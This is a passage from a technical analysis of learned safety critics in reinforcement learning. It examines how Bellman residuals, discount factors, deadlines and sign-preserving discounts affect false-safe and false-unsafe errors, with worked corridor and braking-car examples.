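at every state. The constant function c therefore has zero residual everywhere, and so does every lower constant. Akametalu and colleagues use these solutions to show that the undiscounted update is not a contraction. Zero residual no longer identifies the safety value.

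Raising γ towards 1 during training therefore loosens the bound. The discounted baseline of Chen and colleagues raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which multiplies the factor 1/(1−γ) by ten. The schedule of Kim and Kim multiplies it by about 950. Even if the residual stays level on the training curve, the error can be much larger at the end of such a schedule than at the start.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, drop the discount and examine what the extra solutions mean. Their critic labels each state-action pair safe or unsafe. A pair is unsafe if the current state is already a failure, or if every action at the next state is unsafe. This equation also has many solutions, including one that labels everything unsafe.

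They prove that every other solution describes a region in which the system can stay safe forever. If a state has a safe action, the equation implies that the state is not a failure and that the next state also has a safe action. Repeating this step keeps the system out of failure forever. They also prove that no state outside the region can reach it, since any action leading into the region would be labeled safe, which would put the state inside the region.

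A solution can still label safe states unsafe. Suppose a robot can stay safe indefinitely in either of two rooms with no door between them. Labelling one room safe and the other unsafe satisfies the equation exactly. These solutions can err only towards caution, and the same holds for the real-valued undiscounted equation with finitely many actions. Any bounded solution V of that equation satisfies V(s) ≤ l(s), and the best action never lowers V. Some control therefore keeps the margin at or above V(s) forever, so V never exceeds V_1.

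To avoid the all-unsafe solution, Castellano and colleagues give the algorithm states already known to be safe. A network trains on those states and on transitions that its own labels mark as unsafe. Once the network fits every label, the algorithm recomputes the labels and trains it again, repeating this until the labels agree with the network. In preliminary tests on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, the method outperformed the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues.

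With only two labels, unlike with real values, a mismatch is either absent or complete, so there is no small residual to misread. However, the theorem requires consistency at every state-action pair, while the algorithm checks only the transitions it has stored. The real-valued version needs exact consistency, because if V may fall by ε at each step, it can drift from positive to negative given enough steps.

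### Shorter time steps

The discount factor γ applies per step, so how quickly it discounts over time depends on how long a step lasts. If σ is the step length in seconds and λ is the discount rate per second, then γ = exp(−λσ). For short steps, 1 − γ is close to λσ, so halving σ with λ fixed nearly doubles 1/(1 − γ).

The one-step residual shrinks as well, since less happens in a shorter step. The looping state shows the two effects cancelling. Let λ = 1 and let the critic be 1 too low there:

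| Step σ (seconds) | γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Size of one-step residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 10.5 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 20.5 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 0.025 | 0.975 | 40.5 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 0.0125 | 0.988 | 80.5 | 0.012 | 1 |

To see when this happens in general, rewrite the operator. For any numbers l and x, (1 − γ)l + γ min{l, x} = min{ l, (1 − γ)l + γx }, so the residual is

e(s) = max{ V̂(s) − l(s), V̂(s) − (1 − γ) l(s) − γ max over a of V̂(f(s, a)) }.

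The term V̂(s) − l(s) does not depend on the step at all. If the critic exceeds the margin by 0.1, the residual is at least 0.1 for every σ. Clipping the critic at the margin removes this problem, and the size of the residual is then at most that of the other term. If V̂ is smooth, that term is close to σ·r(s) over a short step, where

r(s) = λ(V̂(s) − l(s)) − D(s)

and D(s) is the fastest rate at which any control can raise V̂ from s. The function r is the residual of a differential equation, measured in margin units per second. If |r| ≤ R at every state, the discrete bound is about σR/(1 − exp(−λσ)), which approaches

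R / λ

as the step goes to zero. The infinite factor has disappeared. Akametalu and colleagues derive a continuous-time safety equation with the same two parts, except that it pulls the value towards the largest possible margin instead of the current one.

Solanki and colleagues prove the R/λ bound for a different value, which adds up a cost over the time spent in a target set. In their example, a point mass with λ = 1 per second, a solver certified that the differential residual was at most 0.1 throughout a square region. This gives an error bound of 0.1, while their learned value differed from a numerical solution by about 0.01. If the 0.1 had been a one-step residual at their training step of 0.05 seconds, the bound would have been about 2, so a residual is hard to interpret without its step length.

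The cancellation also fails if the critic is rough. If a network's output wobbles by 0.005 between neighbouring states, the wobble contributes up to about 0.01 to the one-step residual however short the step, while the factor 1/(1 − γ) keeps growing. Similarly, if model error makes the computed update differ from the true one by up to η, the value error can be as large as (ε + η)/(1 − γ). A wrong friction coefficient shifts the next state in proportion to σ, so its effect on the bound does not vanish as the step gets shorter. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* notes that short steps tend to favour numerical accuracy but slow the convergence of value iteration.

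Keeping γ fixed while shortening the time step stops the factor 1/(1−γ) from growing, but it changes the problem by shortening the time constant 1/λ. With γ = 0.99, the time constant is about 50 seconds for steps of 0.5 seconds and about 2 seconds for steps of 0.02 seconds.

One can also go the other way and compare the critic with a target many steps ahead. The targets of Chen and colleagues take the worst margin over a random number n of steps. They include the critic's own value at the end only with probability δⁿ, and otherwise ignore it. Suppose the sequence continues after each step with probability 0.99, as in their main experiments, and δ = 0.99, one of the values they test. The average of δⁿ is then

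(0.01 · 0.99) / (1 − 0.99 · 0.99) ≈ 0.50.

The multi-step operator at least halves the distance between any two value functions, so the value error is at most twice the multi-step residual. With the one-step operator at γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times the residual. The tighter bound means that a critic with a large error must also have a large multi-step residual, but it doesn't make the critic more accurate. Measuring the multi-step residual requires long stretches of experience, 100 steps on average, and the result applies to the policy that produced them.

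### A deadline instead of a discount

Another way to keep errors finite is to ask only about the next N steps. Let V^k(s) be the best worst-moment margin over the next k steps. Then V^0 = l and

V^k(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V^(k−1)(f(s, a)) }.

A learned version has one function V̂^k for each number of steps to go, or one network that takes k as an extra input. Suppose V̂^0 = l and each V̂^k differs from the update of V̂^(k−1) by at most ε. The undiscounted update never enlarges a difference, so each layer adds at most ε to the error of the layer before it:

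‖V̂^N − V^N‖ ≤ ε + ‖V̂^(N−1) − V^(N−1)‖ ≤ … ≤ Nε.

*CC-AOS* (2026) proves this bound for the closely related problem of when to stop a process if each further step adds a fixed penalty. Its update also takes a minimum, between stopping now and continuing. The looping state again attains the bound. If V̂^k = L − kε, every layer has a residual of −ε, and the last layer's value is Nε too low.

The known function V^0 = l also rules out the spurious solutions, because a constant below every margin does not equal l. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a bounded horizon in this way, and its values remain stable without a discount.

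With ε = 0.01, a horizon of 100 steps gives the same bound of 1 as γ = 0.99, and 200 steps exhaust the range from −1 to 1. Using both a horizon and a discount gives the factor

1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1) = (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ),

which is 63 for N = 100 and γ = 0.99. It becomes N as γ approaches 1, and 1/(1 − γ) as N grows without limit. In continuous time, a deadline of T seconds turns R/λ into R·T, so that T takes the place of the time constant 1/λ.

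The deadline has to be long enough for danger to appear. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and each step lasts half a second. Under full braking, it is still 4 metres short of the line after two steps, so V^2 = +4, but it crosses the line during the third. A perfect two-step critic has zero residual and zero value error, yet it rates the car as safe even though the car cannot avoid the crash.

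## Discounting shifts the safe set even when the residual is zero

A small residual can bring the critic close to V_γ, but V_1 determines whether the machine can stay out of failure. The critic's total error has two parts:

V̂ − V_1 = (V̂ − V_γ) + (V_γ − V_1).

The first bracket is the value error, which training can reduce. The second is the discount bias. It depends only on the system, the margin and γ, so it remains even if the residual is zero at every state.

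### The bias is always optimistic

V_1(s) equals min{ l(s), max over a of V_1(f(s, a)) } and never exceeds l(s). Applying the discounted update to V_1 therefore gives

B[V_1](s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ V_1(s) ≥ V_1(s).

Since B is monotone, applying it repeatedly to V_1 gives a sequence that never decreases. The sequence converges to V_γ, so V_γ ≥ V_1 at every state.

If V_1 is positive at a state, V_γ is positive there too, but V_γ may also be positive where V_1 is negative. Discounting alone can thus produce false-safe errors but never false-unsafe ones.

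Raising γ reduces the bias. It moves weight in the update from l(s) to min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }, which is never larger than l(s), so V_γ falls or stays the same. The set of states where V_γ is positive can therefore only shrink as γ rises, but it still contains every state where V_1 is positive.

Reading γ as the probability that an episode continues helps explain the optimism. If the episode ends before the crash, the car keeps the positive margin it had at that moment, so an early ending counts as survival.

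The car starts 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, with half-second steps. Under full braking, its margins are 20, 11, 4, −1, −4 and −5 metres, where it stays. Working backwards gives V_γ = −4.95 at γ = 0.999 and −4.45 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9 it is +0.03, so even an exact solution of the discounted equation rates the car as safe when it cannot avoid the crash.

### A corridor that ends in failure

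A corridor has a failure state at one end. This state has margin −1, and the system can never leave it. Every other state has margin 1, and every action moves the system one step closer to failure. The system eventually fails from every state, so V_1 = −1 everywhere.

At the failure state, V_γ is also −1. At distance j,

V_γ(j) = (1 − γ)·1 + γ min{1, V_γ(j − 1)} = 1 − γ + γ V_γ(j − 1).

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − V_γ(j) = γ(1 − V_γ(j − 1)). The gap to 1 is 2 at the failure state and shrinks by the factor γ with each step away from it, so

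V_γ(j) = 1 − 2γ^j.

This is positive once γ^j falls below one half, that is, for j > ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

| γ | First distance with a positive V_γ | Time to failure at 50 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 0.14 seconds |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 1.4 seconds |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 14 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 139 seconds |

At γ = 0.99, V_γ is 0.0003 at distance 69 and 0.90 at distance 300, so a threshold slightly above zero would exclude few of the false-safe states. The discount bias at distance j is 2(1 − γ^j), which approaches 2, the whole range of the margin, as j grows.

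No system with the same range of margins and the same time to failure can have a higher V_γ. Let L be the largest possible margin, and suppose that every control brings the margin down to −m or lower within N steps. Where that happens, the gap L − V_γ is at least L + m, because V_γ never exceeds the margin. Each step back along the path shrinks the gap by at most the factor γ, because B[V](s) ≤ (1 − γ)L + γ max over a of V(f(s, a)). Therefore

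V_γ(s) ≤ L − γ^N (L + m),

and V_γ(s) is certain to be negative if γ^N > L/(L + m). The corridor, with L = m = 1, attains this bound exactly.

The bound also depends on where the margin is capped. With γ = 0.99 and the car's margin capped at 50 metres, it guarantees the right sign for a failure 5 metres deep only up to 9 steps ahead. A cap of 5 metres extends this to 68 steps. Lowering the cap doesn't change the failure set or the sign of V_1, but the value then no longer distinguishes a clearance of 5 metres from one of 50.

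### Why engineers raise γ during training

The corridor is a reason to choose γ close to 1, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the worst-case bound is a reason not to. Suppose failure is 100 steps away and the residual is at most ε everywhere. The worst-case bound guarantees a negative critic value only if

1 − 2γ^100 + ε/(1 − γ) < 0, or ε < (1 − γ)(2γ^100 − 1).

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is negative, so even a zero residual is not enough. At γ = 0.9999 the residual must be below 0.0001. The largest residual allowed at any γ is about 0.0014, at γ ≈ 0.997.

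A schedule that starts low and ends high is a practical compromise. At a low γ, the target depends mostly on the present margin, and errors in the critic's own predictions fade quickly. Hsu and colleagues found that starting at 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and that their network then could not learn the value function well. They therefore used the schedule

γ = min{ 1 − 0.2 · 0.5^⌊20x/T⌋, 0.999999 },

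where x is the number of updates so far, T is the total, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It starts at 0.8 and halves 1 − γ after every twentieth of training. Halfway through, γ is about 0.9998, and it reaches its cap after 90% of the updates.

They used this schedule for a point particle and, it appears, for both of their tasks with six state variables. For the simulated car and a second set of point-particle experiments, they kept γ at 0.9999 throughout. So starting with a high γ does not always cause failure on small problems.

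Late in such a schedule, a critic can lag far behind while its residual looks good. Suppose a critic has learned V_γ for γ = 0.99 perfectly in the corridor, and γ then rises to 0.999. Its new residual is

(0.999 − 0.99) · 2 · 0.99^(j−1),

which is at most 0.018 anywhere and only 0.0009 at distance 300. At that distance the critic's value is +0.90, while the new true value is −0.48. The residual is less than a thousandth of the value error of 1.38, and the sign is wrong.

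The lag is optimistic in general, because V_γ falls as γ rises. Exact updates from the old solution move down towards the new one without overshooting, so stopping early leaves the values too high. On the lunar lander, Hsu and colleagues made 5 million gradient updates, 500,000 of them after γ reached its cap. Even if each of those were an exact update at every state, the contraction property would guarantee only that the error fell to 61% of its size when γ reached the cap. That is a weak guarantee for the final stage, though actual convergence can be much faster.

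The final γ also limits what a discounted critic can represent. In the corridor, even an exact solution would give a false-safe value at 69 or more steps with the final γ of Chen and colleagues' discounted baseline, and at 6,932 or more steps with Kim and Kim's final γ.

### When discounting is conservative

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some control can satisfy the constraints forever. For the safety operator B, V_γ ≥ V_1, so the set that V_γ marks as safe contains the viability kernel and may be larger. *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes this formulation the opposite way, writing that Fisac and colleagues learn a conservative approximation of the kernel.

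Hsu and colleagues describe their own discount as conservative, "unlike the previously derived safety-only analog". Their operator is for reach-avoid problems, in which the system must reach a target without failing on the way. Let r(s) be a target margin, positive exactly inside the target. With positive values meaning success, their update is

(1 − γ) min{ r(s), l(s) } + γ min{ l(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }.

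If the episode ends before the system reaches the target, r(s) is negative, so the score is negative and the episode now counts as a failure. The first minimum is never larger than the second, so discounting can only lower the value. Hsu and colleagues prove that the resulting set of successful states always lies inside the true one and grows towards it as γ approaches 1, under mild conditions.

The mirror-image example replaces the corridor's failure state with a target where r = 1, and sets r = −1 elsewhere and l = 1 everywhere. The discounted value j steps from the target is then 2γ^j − 1. At γ = 0.99, this is negative from 69 steps on, so states at least that far away are wrongly classified as unable to reach the target.

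The two results agree because discounting gives too little weight to distant events, which is cautious when the event is success and optimistic when it is a crash. The guarantee of Hsu and colleagues covers only the exact solution, so the false successes of their trained networks come from learning errors rather than the discount.

### The minimum discounted reward

The earlier discount of Akametalu and colleagues also shifts the safe set. In discrete time, their value Z satisfies

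Z(s) = min{ l(s), (1 − γ) L + γ max over a of Z(f(s, a)) }.

The operator B can be written in the same form with l(s) in place of L:

B[V](s) = min{ l(s), (1 − γ) l(s) + γ max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Since l(s) ≤ L, applying B to a function never gives a larger value than applying the other operator to it. Both operators are monotone, so V_1 ≤ V_γ ≤ Z, and the bias of B is no larger at the same γ. For the doomed car with a cap of 50 metres and γ = 0.99, Z is about −2.3, while V_γ is −4.45 and V_1 is −5. In the corridor, where every state outside failure already has the largest margin, V_γ and Z both equal 1 − 2γ^j.

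Akametalu and colleagues say plainly that no single level of Z marks the boundary of the safe set. They bracket it instead. Every state with Z ≤ 0 is unsafe. If the worst moment always arrives within τ seconds, every unsafe state also satisfies

Z ≤ L(1 − exp(−λτ)),

where λ is the discount rate per second. States above this higher threshold are safe, and those between the two thresholds remain undecided.

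In the example of a point mass that must stay inside a box, τ is 2 seconds. The upper threshold is 0.18L at λ = 0.1 and 0.33L at λ = 0.2, so the weaker discount leaves a narrower undecided band. Because V_γ ≤ Z, the upper threshold also works for V_γ. The threshold requires a known limit on how long the worst moment can take to arrive, which is hard to provide for a complicated robot.

### Discounts that keep the sign

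Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* builds on this fact. Its safety version is

W(s) = max over controls of inf over t ≥ 0 of exp(−λt) l(s_t),

where inf is the greatest lower bound, needed because the smallest value may be approached without ever occurring. The paper works out the case in which the controller tries to reach a set, and obtains the safety version by letting the controller maximise instead. If checks happen only at the time steps, the update is

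W(s) = min{ l(s), γ max over a of W(f(s, a)) },

which is a contraction with factor γ. If every control leads to failure within a fixed time, W is negative, and if some control avoids failure forever, it is not.

Akametalu and colleagues rejected this weighting because it shrinks distant positive margins, which is still its weakness. Along a path that stays safe forever, the weighted margins shrink towards zero, so their infimum cannot be positive. Over an infinite horizon, W is therefore exactly 0 at every safe state. Similarly, the value in the reach version is negative if the system can reach the target and 0 if it cannot. One passage in the paper identifies the reachable set as the states whose value is at or below zero, which would include every state. The paper's formal proposition correctly uses a strict inequality.

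With a deadline of T seconds, values can be positive but no larger than M·exp(−λT), where M is the largest absolute margin. If M = 1, λ = 1 per second and T = 5 seconds, no safe state can have a value above 0.007.

Li and colleagues had already used a sign-preserving discount in discrete time, for reach-avoid problems with an adversary. They prove that the value has the correct sign for every γ below 1, so γ doesn't need to approach 1. When they adapt the method to safety alone, the value is again 0 on the viability kernel and negative everywhere else.

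Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, replace the minimum with a sum over time. Their travel cost h is zero outside the target and negative inside it for at least one control. The value is the smallest total cost any control can achieve, with a cost incurred t seconds from now weighted by exp(−λt). If the target is an open set, the value is negative exactly when the system can enter the target. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can optimize this ordinary discounted sum without a special update.

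### The price of keeping the sign

If the system first reaches the target after time t, every earlier moment contributes nothing negative to the weighted reach cost. Every later margin has a weight of at most exp(−λt), so

|W| ≤ M exp(−λt).

For the travel cost, let M bound the size of h. The largest possible total comes from staying in the target forever:

∫ from t to ∞ of M exp(−λs) ds = (M/λ) exp(−λt).

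The two bounds are equal at λ = 1 per second. If M = 1 and the value error can be up to 0.01 at every state, a critic can output 0 for any state whose arrival time exceeds ln(100) ≈ 4.6 seconds. Each additional second of warning requires an error about 2.7 times smaller.

Short visits, such as a car clipping an obstacle and driving on, are even harder to detect with the travel cost. If the system enters the target after t seconds and stays only 0.05 seconds, the total is at most 0.049·exp(−t), so the same error can make the visit undetectable if it starts more than about 1.6 seconds ahead. The weighted reach cost depends on the depth of the visit, not its duration.

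In the corridor, W(j) = −γ^j, and therefore V_γ = 1 + 2W. The two values contain the same information, with the zero in a different place:

| Distance to failure, γ = 0.99 | V_γ | W |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | −0.81 | −0.90 |
| 69 steps | +0.0003 | −0.50 |
| 300 steps | +0.90 | −0.049 |
| 459 steps | +0.98 | −0.0099 |
| 1,000 steps | +0.9999 | −0.00004 |

If the sign is kept, the first false-safe state moves from 69 steps to the first distance j where the critic's error exceeds γ^j. Suppose a critic equals W up to distance 458 and outputs 0 from distance 459 on. Its residual is 0.0099 at distance 459 and zero everywhere else, because each 0 beyond that distance matches the 0 one step closer. The value error never exceeds 0.0099, yet the critic gives infinitely many doomed states the same value as safe ones.

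Li and colleagues had this problem even when they stored values in a table instead of a neural network. In theory their reach-avoid set does not depend on γ, but the computed sets differed somewhat between discount factors. They suggest this happened because powers of a small γ are hard to tell from zero. They also used a neural network to learn a viability kernel for three carts with six state variables in total. Only 79.2% of 1,000 simulated trajectories that started inside it stayed within the constraints for 600 steps. They had used a larger network because a smaller one gave unsatisfactory results, so vanishing values are only one plausible cause of the failures.

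For reach-avoid problems, subtracting a penalty p at each update lowers the exact value by between p and p/(1 − γ). On the three carts, the success rate from states marked as successful rose from 85.4% without a penalty to 91.3% at p = 0.05, while that set of states shrank by about a sixth. This remedy does not carry over directly to the safety-only version, because safe states there have a value of exactly 0 and any penalty makes all of them negative.

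A slower discount lets distant failures affect the value more, but it can make the value function harder to learn. The reach-cost paper guarantees a limit on the steepness of its infinite-horizon value only if λ is at least the rate at which nearby states can separate. If that rate is 3 per second, the guarantee requires λ ≥ 3, and an error of 0.01 can then hide any failure more than about 1.5 seconds away.

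A slower discount also loosens the worst-case bound. For a failure 100 steps away in the corridor, the bound guarantees a negative critic value only if the residual is below (1 − γ)γ^100. This threshold is largest at γ ≈ 0.99, where it is about 0.0037. The corresponding threshold is 0.0014 for V_γ and 0.01 for an undiscounted critic with a deadline of 100 steps. The comparison is too favorable to W, because any negative error at a safe state makes that state look unsafe.

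## How the minimum limits the spread of optimistic errors

The corridor requires a γ close to 1, but a lower γ makes the worst-case factor 1/(1 − γ) smaller. That factor follows from the contraction property alone, which does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. The minimum in B can stop an overestimate from spreading where an underestimate would continue. When failure has a deadline, this removes most of the conflict over the choice of γ.

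### Where errors travel and where they stop

Subtracting V_γ = B[V_γ] from V̂ = B[V̂] + e gives

Δ(s) = e(s) + γ ( min{ l(s), max V̂(f(s, a)) } − min{ l(s), max V_γ(f(s, a)) } ),

where both maxima run over actions. Suppose there are finitely many actions, so that some action attains each maximum. Let ŝ be the next state under the critic's own greedy action, the one with the highest V̂. Let s′ be the next state under the truly best action, the one with the highest V_γ.

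To limit how far too high the critic can be, follow ŝ. The first maximum equals V̂(ŝ), and the second is at least V_γ(ŝ), so the bracket is at most

min{ l(s), V̂(ŝ) } − min{ l(s), V_γ(ŝ) }.

If l(s) ≤ V_γ(ŝ), the second minimum is l(s) and the first can't exceed it, so nothing optimistic comes back from the next state. Otherwise the difference is at most V̂(ŝ) − V_γ(ŝ), the value error there. Hence

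Δ(s) ≤ e(s) if l(s) ≤ V_γ(ŝ), and Δ(s) ≤ e(s) + γ Δ(ŝ) otherwise.

For values that are too low, follow s′ instead. The same steps give

−Δ(s) ≤ −e(s) if V̂(s′) ≥ l(s), and −Δ(s) ≤ −e(s) − γ Δ(s′) otherwise.

An optimistic error therefore travels back along the critic's greedy path, and it stops where the present margin is no larger than the true value of the next state. A pessimistic error travels back along the truly optimal path, and it stops where the critic's value for the next state is at least the present margin. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states on the greedy path and s_K is the first at which the error stops, then

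Δ(s₀) ≤ e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + … + γ^K e(s_K).

If the error never stops, the sum continues forever, and its limit is the old factor 1/(1 − γ).

A near miss can stop both overestimates and underestimates from spreading. Suppose a car is passing a bollard with 5 metres of clearance, and the true value of the open road beyond is 10. However much the critic overestimates the road, its update at the bollard does not rise above the true value there. An underestimate affects the update only if the critic's value for the road falls below 5.

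The two stopping conditions differ in one respect, and the asymmetry comes from there. The optimistic one depends on the true value, which satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. As long as an optimistic error keeps travelling, l(s) > V_γ(ŝ), and so

V_γ(s) ≥ (1 − γ) l(s) + γ V_γ(ŝ) > V_γ(ŝ).

The true value falls at every step, so the path can never revisit a state. In a system with n states, the error can spread through at most n states, and a critic whose residual is at most ε can be too high by at most nε, for any γ. The pessimistic condition depends instead on V̂, which satisfies the equation only up to the residual, so a pessimistic error can go round a loop forever. The parked car is the simplest case. Its next state was always its current state, and because the critic was too low, the value of that state was always below the margin.

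Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove an averaged counterpart for ordinary rewards. They bound how much worse the critic's greedy policy can be than any comparison policy. The bound averages residuals in the optimistic direction over the states that the greedy policy visits, and residuals in the pessimistic direction over the states that the comparison policy visits. Both averages are multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Xie and Jiang leave out absolute values so that residuals of opposite sign can cancel. The sum along the greedy path above also keeps the signs, up to the point where the minimum ends the sum.

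Contraction alone gives only the symmetric bound, so a contraction proof can't show this difference between the two directions. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *To the Max* (2024) train agents to maximize the largest reward in an episode instead of the sum of rewards, which puts a maximum where a safety critic has a minimum. Both prove that their operators are contractions.

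### When failure has a deadline

Suppose that failure is unavoidable from s within T steps and that failure states are absorbing, so the system never leaves one. At a failure state the next state is the same state, and V_γ equals the margin, so an optimistic error stops there. The critic's greedy path must reach such a state within T steps, because every path does. If the residual is at most ε everywhere, then

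Δ(s) ≤ ε (1 + γ + … + γ^T) ≤ (T + 1) ε.

The last bound does not contain γ at all.

At distance 50 in the corridor, the true discounted value is 1 − 2γ^50, which is −0.21 at γ = 0.99 and −0.90 at γ = 0.999. The sum 1 + γ + … + γ^50 is 40.1 at γ = 0.99 and 49.7 at γ = 0.999. The critic's sign is therefore guaranteed to be correct if ε is below 0.21/40.1 ≈ 0.0052 at γ = 0.99, or below 0.90/49.7 ≈ 0.018 at γ = 0.999. The general bound would require ε to be below 0.0021 and 0.0009, respectively. No better guarantee is possible here, because a critic with a residual of exactly +ε at every state up to distance 50 has an error of exactly ε(1 + γ + … + γ^50) at distance 50.

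At a safe state with margin 1 that leads only to itself, the error can be the full 1/(1 − γ) times the residual, as with the parked car. A critic can therefore assign the state a negative value with a residual barely larger than 1 − γ.

| Largest residual that still guarantees the right sign | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 50 steps away, general bound | 0.0021 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
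| Failure 50 steps away, bound along the greedy path | 0.0052 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Safe self-loop with margin 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it more than three times easier to rule out the false-safe error and ten times harder to rule out the false-unsafe one. For a given residual, a higher γ therefore leaves more room for false-unsafe errors, though how often a network makes them also depends on its starting values and its data. The largest single residual limit that covers both states is about 0.008, at γ ≈ 0.992. An engineer who worries mainly about crashes has reason to choose a higher γ and accept that the filter may take over at states where it doesn't need to.

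This also raises the residual limit calculated earlier for a failure 100 steps away. Under the general bound, the limit was at most about 0.0014 for any γ. Along the greedy path, it is about 0.0098 at γ = 0.9999, close to the 0.01 limit for an undiscounted critic with a 100-step deadline. For false-safe errors, choosing γ no longer requires a compromise between bias and amplification, provided that the residual stays below that limit as γ rises.

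### Failure that a system can leave again

The car in front of the wall doesn't stop existing when it crosses the line, so its failure states are not absorbing. The sign argument still works if every control brings the margin down to −m or lower within N steps. Let L be the largest possible margin and follow the greedy path. At the first state with margin −m or lower, the update is at most −m, so the critic's value is at most −m + ε. At each earlier state,

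V̂(s) ≤ ε + (1 − γ) L + γ V̂(ŝ).

Working backwards gives

V̂(s) ≤ L − γ^N (L + m) + ε (1 + γ + … + γ^N).

The first part is the bound that held for V_γ itself, and the second is the travelling error.

A car 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second will be at least 5 metres past the line after five half-second steps, whatever the driver does. With the margin capped at 50 metres, the critic must give this state a negative value if the residual is below 0.39 metres at γ = 0.99, or 0.79 metres at γ = 0.999. The general bound requires residuals below 0.045 and 0.005 metres to guarantee the same result. A car parked safely 5 metres before the line can get a negative value once the residual exceeds 0.05 metres at γ = 0.99, or 0.005 metres at γ = 0.999. With a largest residual of 0.1 metres, the critic could not rate the moving car as safe at either discount, but it could still rate the parked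 car as unsafe.

The deadline must hold for every control, though. If a robot can put off an unavoidable failure for thousands of steps, for example by circling until its battery runs out, the critic's greedy path may be that long, and the bound is then little better than 1/(1 − γ).

### Counting steps instead of discounting

*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) quotes a theorem of Bertsekas that is the closest published result to these path bounds. In a stochastic shortest path problem, a controller incurs an undiscounted cost at each step until it reaches a terminal state. A cost estimate is optimistic when it is too low. It can be too low by at most the largest residual in that direction times the expected number of steps to the terminal state under the estimate's greedy policy. It can be too high by at most the largest residual in the other direction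 times the expected number of steps under the optimal policy.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is then a special case. Discounting amounts to ending the process with probability 1 − γ at every step, which takes 1/(1 − γ) steps on average under any policy. Bertsekas writes that the step counts are easy to find "only in the presence of special problem structure", and gives discounting as his only example. A known deadline for failure is another example. The safety operator also takes a minimum, which these problems lack, and this can stop an error from spreading before the process ends.

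The deadline bound from *CC-AOS* adds up the largest absolute residual at each stage of a stopping problem, so it gives the same limit for optimistic and pessimistic errors. In the paper's measurements on held-out recordings of engine noise, the average absolute one-step residual was between 0.003 and 0.011, but the 95th percentile was as high as 0.045. With a residual of that size at each of 40 stages, the bound would allow an error of 1.8, which makes it useless because the value in that problem cannot exceed 0.5.

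In *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Hansson and Wahlberg (2026) replace the single step count with a separate count for each state. They start from a known bound on the value error, not from a residual, and bound how much a controller loses by acting on the estimate. The loss is at most twice the error bound at the possible next states, added up over every state the controller visits before it finishes, with repeat visits counted each time. Errors far from the states it visits therefore add nothing to the bound. Their deterministic example shows that neither the factor of two nor the dependence on the number of steps can be improved in general.

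### Uneven residuals

The path sum also explains how a critic can be badly wrong where its residual is tiny. The corridor critic that lagged behind when γ rose to 0.999 was 1.38 too high at distance 300, where its residual was 0.0009. That error is the discounted sum of the residuals at all 300 states on the way to failure. The residuals are largest next to the failure state, and the last 100 states before failure contribute nearly two thirds of the error. A residual check that samples mostly ordinary operation, far from failure, would miss most of the residuals that produce this error.

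The residual limit can therefore vary between states. Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026) analyze this for deterministic systems with additive costs in *Value iteration with stopping criterion*. Their algorithm stops when one more update changes the value by less than a tolerance that may depend on the state. The remaining error is at most the larger of two discounted sums of that tolerance, one along a path of the computed policy and one along an optimal path. If the tolerance shrinks fast enough as the system approaches its goal, both sums stay finite even without discounting (γ = 1).

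In their example with two state variables, a tolerance proportional to a suitable measure of the state's distance from the goal let the algorithm stop after 7, 9 and 12 iterations at three levels of precision. With a constant tolerance, it took 13, 15 and 18 iterations and the guarantees were weaker. The theory assumes exact updates, so it doesn't cover a neural network. The analogous approach for a safety critic would be to require the smallest residuals just before failure, because errors there carry back to every earlier state from which failure is unavoidable.

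Tracing the pessimistic path is harder because nobody knows the optimal actions. For random processes with a fixed end date, *Monte Carlo methods via a dual approach* (2011) avoids this problem by considering every policy. It uses an estimate to construct an upper bound on the true value, and proves that the gap between the bound and the estimate is the expected value of the largest sum of one-step errors that any policy could accumulate along the random path. Because the true value lies below the upper bound, this gap also limits how far the estimate can fall below the true value. Searching over all policies can make this limit much looser than a sum along the optimal path alone.

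### Residuals of one sign

If only false-safe errors matter, negative residuals do no harm. Suppose first that the critic nowhere exceeds its own update, so V̂ ≤ B[V̂] at every state. The monotonicity argument that gave V_1 ≤ V_γ then applies to V̂ as well, so

V̂ ≤ V_γ.

There is no factor 1/(1 − γ) here, however large the negative residuals are. The same argument applies to the controller π that follows the critic's greedy actions. It satisfies B^π[V̂] = B[V̂], so V̂ ≤ V_γ^π as well, which means the controller achieves at least the discounted value that the critic assigns. Hansen proves the corresponding result for shortest paths. If one update does not raise the cost estimate at any state, the greedy policy reaches the goal at no more than the estimated cost.

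Now let the residual be positive in places, but never above ε₊. Lowering every next value by a constant c lowers the update by at most γc, so

B[V̂ − c] ≥ B[V̂] − γc ≥ V̂ − ε₊ − γc.

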